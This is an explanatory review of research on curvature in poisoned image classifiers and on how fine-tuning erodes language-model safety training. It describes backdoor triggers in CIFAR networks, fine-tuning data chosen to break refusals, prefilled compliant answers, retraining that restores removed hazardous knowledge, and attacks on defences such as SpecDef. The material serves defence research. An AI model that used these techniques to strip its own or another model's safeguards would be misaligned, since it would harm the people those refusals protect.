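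For deep networks, the relevant distance is between features rather than pixels. In a CIFAR-10 network with 1% of the training data poisoned, Granziol found that adding the trigger to images from the other nine classes moved their average features from between 5.1 and 6.2 units from the target class's mean to between 1.1 and 1.8. This supports the idea that triggered images become near-copies of the poisoned examples, but Granziol did not measure ℓ for these networks, so the result does not establish that r is small enough to hide the spike.

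### Triggers in poisoned CIFAR networks

Granziol then trained 110-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with a small L-shaped trigger. As the share of poisoned images rose, the attack began to work before the top eigenvector of the input-space Hessian resembled the trigger. This lag is consistent with the theory but does not confirm its formula, because the theory describes the Hessian at a single triggered input and the experiment used an average over images.

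On CIFAR-100, the trigger's match with the top eigenvector later collapsed, even though the attack still worked. Granziol found that the trigger had moved to other eigenvectors. It also moved in the CIFAR-10 networks, including the series described earlier. The table also gives the overlap, where 1 would be a perfect match. Some of the networks had a penalty on the squared length of the input gradient.

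| Gradient penalty | Poisoned share | Best-matching eigenvector | Overlap with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1st | 0.50 |
| None | 2% | 2nd | 0.38 |
| None | 3% | 1st | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 0.8% | 3rd | 0.67 |
| 10,000 | 0.9% | 2nd | 0.79 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 2nd | 0.94 |
| 10,000 | 2% | 1st | 0.95 |

A defender who checked the top three eigenvectors would have found the best match in all seven networks. But this check would not catch poison that takes effect before it is visible in any eigenvector.

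Spectral detection did well against a trigger that people can hardly see, a slight warping of the whole image. The top eigenvector showed a grid pattern when only 0.1% of the data was poisoned. The pattern disappeared once a gradient penalty had made the attack ineffective.

### What a gradient penalty costs

The gradient penalty acts on the slope in every direction, so the defender does not need to find the trigger's direction. In Granziol's analysis, it shrinks the steepest directions fastest and also reduces the model's capacity to fit data. The table shows networks trained with 2% of the data poisoned and the images randomly cropped and flipped.

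| Penalty strength | Accuracy, 90 epochs | Attack success, 90 epochs | Accuracy, 450 epochs | Attack success, 450 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 80.9% | 82.1% | 84.2% | 88.2% |
| 30,000 | 79.2% | 72.0% | 82.3% | 82.0% |
| 100,000 | 75.2% | 6.6% | 79.1% | 70.7% |

After 90 epochs, the strongest penalty almost eliminated the attack's effect, but accuracy was 5.7 points lower than with the weakest penalty. Training five times as long recovered 3.9 of those points but also restored most of the attack's effect.

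Granziol concludes that longer training improves the trade-off between accuracy and safety, but the improvement is small at best. At an attack success of 82%, longer training raised accuracy from 80.9% to 82.3%. At an attack success of around 71%, accuracy was practically the same after 90 epochs (79.2%) and 450 epochs (79.1%).

The penalty could also make surviving poisons harder to detect. Granziol shows that it works like an increase in ℓ in the kernel model, and by the formula for Λ, doubling ℓ cuts the spike to a sixteenth for the same distance and shift in the prediction. Granziol argues instead that the increase makes poisons easier to detect. In the trained networks, the penalty did not make detection harder. With 1% of the CIFAR-10 data poisoned, it raised the best overlap with the trigger from 0.50 to 0.94, perhaps because it removed other sharp directions that had obscured the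 trigger.

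## Language models: safety training and high-curvature weight directions

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but further training on harmless data can undo much of this safety training. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, gave Llama-3.1-8B, a chat model with 8 billion weights, extra safety training on about 10,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. It then complied with none of the harmful requests in a standard test. After they fine-tuned it on 100 examples from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions and answers, it complied with 59.6%. A version whose extra safety training used only 256 examples went from 0% to 85.7%.

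Earlier work attributed the loss of safety to a minority of harmless examples whose gradients resemble those of harmful ones. Guo and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning models on the 100 Alpaca examples with the least resemblance. The models still complied with 53% to 55% of harmful requests, or 62% to 71% when the examples were ranked another way, compared with 63% to 83% after training on random examples. Selecting examples carefully can therefore reduce the loss of safety but does not prevent it.

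Two explanations published in 2026 are based on weight-space curvature instead. According to both, refusals depend on a few sharp directions, but the explanations differ on when those directions become sharp.

### How a path can bend into sharp directions

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, measure safety by the average log-probability that a model gives to ideal responses. They assume that the safety-trained model already matches the ideal distribution exactly. Any change in its outputs then makes it less safe, and for a small weight change Δ the loss of safety is

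½ ΔᵀFΔ + O(‖Δ‖³)

where F is the Fisher information matrix computed on safety examples.

If F has only a few large eigenvalues, a random weight change should do almost no harm. In a model with 3 billion weights, ten directions would contain on average about three billionths of its squared length. To explain why fine-tuning is so much more damaging, Springer and colleagues propose three conditions:

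1. F has d large eigenvalues, and the rest add up to almost nothing.
2. At the start of fine-tuning, the gradient g of the new task's loss has almost no component along the d sharp directions.
3. The vector Hg, where H is the Hessian of the new task's loss, does have a component along them.

Hg describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. If training follows the gradient continuously for a time t, the weights θ move by

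θ(t) − θ(0) = −tg + ½t²Hg + O(t³)

The first term has no component in the sharp directions, but the second has one proportional to t². The loss of safety depends on the square of that component, so it grows as t⁴.

Suppose safety has curvature 100 along a direction s and none along u, and the fine-tuning loss is u + 0.1us. At the origin, this loss has no slope along s. As training lowers u, a slope along s appears, and s grows as 0.05t², where t is the training time. Safety then falls by 50s², or 0.125t⁴, which is 0.008 at t = 0.5, 0.125 at t = 1 and 2 at t = 2. Doubling the time multiplies the damage by 16, so it can seem to appear suddenly.

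The published proof has a gap because, along this path, the error in the quadratic formula is of order t³, which is larger than t⁴ when t is small. The gap closes if g has no first-order effect on the probabilities of the safe responses. The t³ term must then be zero, since otherwise a small step in one direction would give a negative loss of safety, which is impossible. Even then, the t⁴ term depends partly on how the log-probabilities of those responses curve along g. The three conditions don't account for this curvature, which could cancel the drift. If g has even a small effect on safety, the damage first grows as t².

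### What this means for fixed protected directions

Springer and colleagues conclude that defences fail if they choose the protected directions once and never change them. This follows for a defence that only checks whether the first gradient avoids the sharp directions, but not for one that removes the component along those directions from every weight update. In the example, the second kind of defence would keep s at zero however long training lasted.

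Removing a fixed set of directions can still fail if the sharp directions rotate as the weights change. Springer and colleagues bound this rotation but do not prove that it causes damage. In their extended theorem, rotation subtracts a term proportional to t² from the guaranteed drift, so the fourth-power law holds only if the bending is stronger than the rotation. Whether a fixed set is good enough therefore depends on how fast the sharp directions rotate in real models, which the theory does not determine.

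### Tests of the theory

To test the first condition, Springer and colleagues computed Fisher matrices for individual weight matrices in two small language models, using 100 safe responses. The eigenvalues fell steeply. But a Fisher matrix built from 100 gradients has at most 100 non-zero eigenvalues, so only the decline within those 100 is informative.

They then fine-tuned both models on seven datasets and calculated how far each model's final weight change extended along the sharp directions. A judge model scored the answers to harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5. The table shows the scores for the 3-billion-weight Llama-3.2.

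| Fine-tuning data | All weights trained | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| 100 random Alpaca examples | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| 100 mathematics problems | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| 100 Alpaca examples chosen to break safety | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.82 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Answers to harmful requests | 4.51 | 4.89 |

When all the weights were trained, the overlap with the sharp directions separated the damaging datasets from the harmless ones, except for the specially chosen Alpaca examples. The overlap had no clear relation to damage with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices that are added to them.

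These results partly support the idea that movement along sharp directions harms safety. They do not show whether curvature bent the path the weights took, because the overlap is calculated from the final weight change. Springer and colleagues did not measure Hg, which they consider too computationally demanding, or check how the damage grew over time.

### Flattening and re-sharpening

Guo and colleagues also measured Fisher matrices for separate weight matrices, comparing refusals with answers to SciQ, a set of science questions. In the baseline model, before the extra safety training, the top direction accounted for 0.491 of the sum of the 64 largest eigenvalues for refusals and 0.271 for science answers. In the second-to-last layer, the figures were 0.718 and 0.223. But another measure gave similar numbers of important directions, 8 for refusals and 11 for science answers.

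Refusals may have a more concentrated spectrum because they are very similar to each other. As in image classifiers, examples whose gradients point in similar directions produce a large eigenvalue. Science answers differ from question to question, so their gradients are probably more spread out.

The extra safety training lowered the top eigenvalue for refusals about a hundredfold in most layers. Fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples then raised it 11.2-fold in the last layer's matrix that passes on the result of the layer's main computation, but it fell further in most middle layers. In a model trained on SciQ, the same fine-tuning raised the last layer's top eigenvalue for science answers only 1.2-fold.

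Guo and colleagues interpret this as a routing fault, in which the model still recognises harmful requests but its last layers no longer turn that recognition into a refusal. The ease of repair supports this interpretation. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, training on 10 safety examples brought compliance with harmful requests back to 0%, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. Starting the model's answer with a refusal phrase lowered compliance from 59.6% to 2.1% without any training.

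The curvature figures are harder to interpret because these Fisher matrices use a fixed refusal as the label, so their eigenvalues depend on how well the model predicts that refusal. Guo and colleagues took the 100 test inputs from the safety-training data. A model that has learned those refusals has small gradients on them, and gradients a tenth as long give eigenvalues a hundredth as large. The flattening could thus be an effect of confidence, like the one that undermined SOAR. The later sharpening could likewise result from losing the refusals, although this does not explain why the middle layers kept flattening.

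In another experiment, they copied the last layer's output at the start of the answer from the safe model into the fine-tuned one, which restored 96.9% of the preference for refusing. Apart from a final rescaling and conversion into scores, that output alone determines the first token. The result therefore does little to show where in the network the damage occurred, since a figure near 100% was likely wherever it was.

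### Where the two accounts conflict

Springer and colleagues theorise that the safety-trained model is already in a sharp region and that fine-tuning moves it away from safe behaviour. Guo and colleagues found that the safety-trained model was much flatter than the baseline and that sharpness returned in the last layer during fine-tuning. A defence based on the theory would track the sharp directions throughout the network, whereas the measurements are a reason to concentrate on the last layers.

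The conflict may be smaller than it looks. If the loss of safety is proportional to the top eigenvalue and to t⁴, reducing that eigenvalue a hundredfold delays a given amount of damage by a factor of only 100^(1/4), or about 3.2, so a flatter model could still lose its refusals quickly. With Guo and colleagues' settings, training on 100 examples took only 25 updates. Measuring the loss of safety after each update would show whether it grows as the fourth power of t, and measuring the top eigenvalues at the same points would show whether sharpening comes before or after the damage.

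Curvature may not be needed to explain the fragility of safety training. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) directly calculates how each training step changes the probability of a safe response. It splits the change into a driving force from the new data and a rebound force that pushes against the model's present behaviour. In the simplest version of its formula, the rebound against refusals is ten times as strong in a model that always refuses in the same words as in one that uses ten different refusals equally often.

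Their theory assumes that the influence of one example on another stays roughly stable during fine-tuning. It predicts that a model that has lost its safety training will relearn it faster than it first learned it. Experiments on safety, broader misbehaviour and text sentiment matched this prediction, which also fits the quick repairs that Guo and colleagues report. Narrow, repetitive refusals could also produce both the concentrated Fisher spectrum and the fragility of safety training, without the spectrum causing the fragility.

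### Fine-tuning with LoRA and ASAM

If sharpness makes refusals fragile, a flatter training path should protect them. Guo and colleagues tried ASAM, a version of sharpness-aware minimisation that addresses the rescaling objection by adapting its uphill step to the size of the weights. They also tried LoRA. The table shows the share of harmful requests that each model complied with after fine-tuning on 100 or 5,000 Alpaca examples.

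| Model and extra safety examples | Ordinary, 100 | ASAM, 100 | LoRA, 100 | Ordinary, 5,000 | ASAM, 5,000 | LoRA, 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, none | 75.4% | 63.3% | 2.4% | 71.2% | 68.5% | 44.8% |
| Llama, 256 | 85.7% | 77.6% | 24.5% | 74.8% | 67.3% | 58.8% |
| Llama, about 10,000 | 59.6% | 42.1% | 11.0% | 67.6% | 49.4% | 31.2% |
| Qwen, none | 63.6% | 32.7% | 4.5% | 57.9% | 60.3% | 9.1% |
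| Qwen, 256 | 72.4% | 18.7% | 0.1% | 69.4% | 52.1% | 21.2% |
| Qwen, about 10,000 | 67.5% | 24.5% | 2.5% | 57.6% | 34.2% | 16.7% |

With 100 examples, ASAM lowered compliance by 8 to 54 percentage points. With 5,000, it barely helped the two models without extra safety training. It still helped the models trained on about 10,000 extra safety examples, and for Llama the benefit was as large as with 100 examples. LoRA helped more in every case, but its benefit shrank from 49–73 points to 16–49. Guo and colleagues conclude that controlling sharpness delays the damage but cannot prevent it from accumulating.

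They attribute both benefits to lower sharpness in the last layers, but report curvature only for ordinary fine-tuning. LoRA may work simply by changing the model less. Ordinary fine-tuning on 5,000 examples reduced Llama's score from 68.6% to 28.0% on MMLU, a four-option general-knowledge test where guessing would score about 25%. With LoRA, the score was 65.3%. However, LoRA failed to protect Springer and colleagues' Llama model, which became more harmful when trained on bad financial advice with LoRA than when all its weights were trained.

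The large fall in MMLU also weakens the claim that safety is uniquely fragile. Even 100 examples lowered Llama's score to 55.0%. Qwen's score fell only from 74.3% to 69.7%, so the contrast with its loss of refusals was much clearer.

### Repairing safety through the flat directions

Curvature can also guide a repair after fine-tuning. Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, raise the loss on harmful text while trying to leave the loss on useful text unchanged. Their update has the form

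Δθ = H⁻¹ ∇L_harm

where H is the Hessian of the loss on useful text and L_harm is the loss on harmful text. Dividing by curvature makes the update small in directions that matter to useful text and large in flat ones.

Suppose the loss on useful text has curvature 100 along one direction and 0.1 along another, and the loss on harmful text has slope 1 along both. Moving 0.05 along each raises the harmful loss by 0.1 and the useful loss by 0.125. Moving 0.0001 along the sharp direction and 0.1 along the flat one also raises the harmful loss by about 0.1, but raises the useful loss by only 0.0005. Most of the repair therefore happens in flat directions, which a defence aimed at top eigendirections would ignore.

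Bach and colleagues approximate the inverse Hessian from a short history of gradients and update only LoRA weights. They fine-tuned three chat models on Dolly, a set of 15,000 ordinary instructions, then repaired them. The table compares the models' share of harmful responses with the share under SaLoRA, which is designed to preserve safety during fine-tuning.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | With SaLoRA | After repair |
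|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 1.4% | 25.5% | 8.1% | 3.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.0% | 24.7% | 3.4% | 1.5% |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0% | 21.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The repair slightly raised the loss on Dolly in all three models, but accuracy on mathematical word problems improved. The repair was much less effective when an attacker supplied the first four tokens of a compliant answer. Under this attack, Llama-3.1 gave harmful responses to 63.0% of requests with the repair, compared with 78.4% without it and 47.4% before fine-tuning.

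Bach and colleagues argue that fine-tuning leaves the loss landscape for harmful text largely intact. They moved the weights of a Llama-3 model along two chosen directions and found that fine-tuning changed the pattern of curvature by only 1.5% for harmful text, compared with 20.4% for general text. Two directions out of billions is a very small sample, but the result is consistent with Guo and colleagues' view that fine-tuning hides safety behaviour more than it erases it.

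### A penalty for guard models

Some systems use a separate guard model to screen requests, and these models can lose their safety training too. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three guard models on 2,000 Alpaca examples, and the refusal rate of one of them, Granite Guardian, fell from 85% to 0%.

Their defence, FW-SSR, penalises changes in the model's internal activations along directions that separate harmful from harmless requests. The penalty increases when its gradient conflicts with the task's gradient. Granite Guardian still refused 75% of harmful requests after fine-tuning with FW-SSR. For WildGuard, another guard model, attacks succeeded 9.2% of the time before fine-tuning, 17.1% after ordinary fine-tuning and 3.6% after fine-tuning with FW-SSR.

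The refusal rates come from only 20 prompts, so 75% means 15 refusals. Hossain and colleagues call their direction weights Fisher information, but they calculate these weights from the average squared activation, which involves no gradient or curvature. Their results tables also compare FW-SSR only with the original models and unprotected fine-tuning. The results show that holding safety-related activations in place can help, even with directions chosen once, but they do not show that weighting by curvature adds anything.

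### Sharpening a model on purpose

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can retrain it, and the developer cannot make them use a protective training method. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) therefore tried the opposite of flattening, raising the largest weight-space eigenvalues before release so that further training would be slow or break the model.

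The learning rate must stay below 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue, or updates overshoot and training diverges. Suppose the useful direction has curvature 1. If the largest eigenvalue is 9, an update can remove up to about 22% of the remaining distance along the useful direction. If the largest eigenvalue is a million, the limit is 0.0002%, and halving the distance takes about 350,000 updates. Updates this small may also be lost to rounding.

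Rosati and colleagues control curvature through the weight matrices. If a network's output is a · b · c · x, where a, b and c are weights, its second derivative with respect to a and c is bx, so raising b raises the curvature. They prove more generally that the largest singular value of a weight matrix (the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector) sets a lower bound on the largest singular value of the Hessian. The bound also depends on how well the neighbouring layers' directions line up with those of the matrix.

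SpecDef multiplies the largest singular values of a few matrices by a constant and adds linear layers that cancel the effect on the output. It uses the fact behind the rescaling objection, that a network's sharpness can change enormously while its function stays the same. With a multiplier of a billion, scores on standard tests changed by no more than one percentage point.

The main test used a version of Llama-3.1-8B from which another method had removed hazardous biology knowledge. Without SpecDef, retraining restored more than 60% accuracy on questions about that knowledge within about 120 steps. None of the earlier defences withstood retraining at every learning rate tried. When SpecDef multiplied 25 singular values in each of five layers by 10,000, every run diverged within about 20 steps at all five learning rates, and accuracy stayed around 20%.

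A 20-billion-weight model trained with LoRA also diverged in every run at a multiplier of 10,000. Fine-tuning Llama on harmful answers was harder to block, and every run diverged only at a multiplier of a million. Smaller multipliers sometimes made training faster, because the gradients grew while the updates remained stable. Raising the top eigenvalues a little can therefore be a worse defence than leaving them unchanged.

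SpecDef slows both harmful and harmless training, so it also prevents users from adapting the model for legitimate purposes. Rosati and colleagues further prove that, for a broad class of methods that slow training in this way, including their own, an attacker with enough knowledge can restore fast training with an overhead that grows only linearly with model size. They consider such methods more promising for preventing accidental misuse than for stopping determined attackers.
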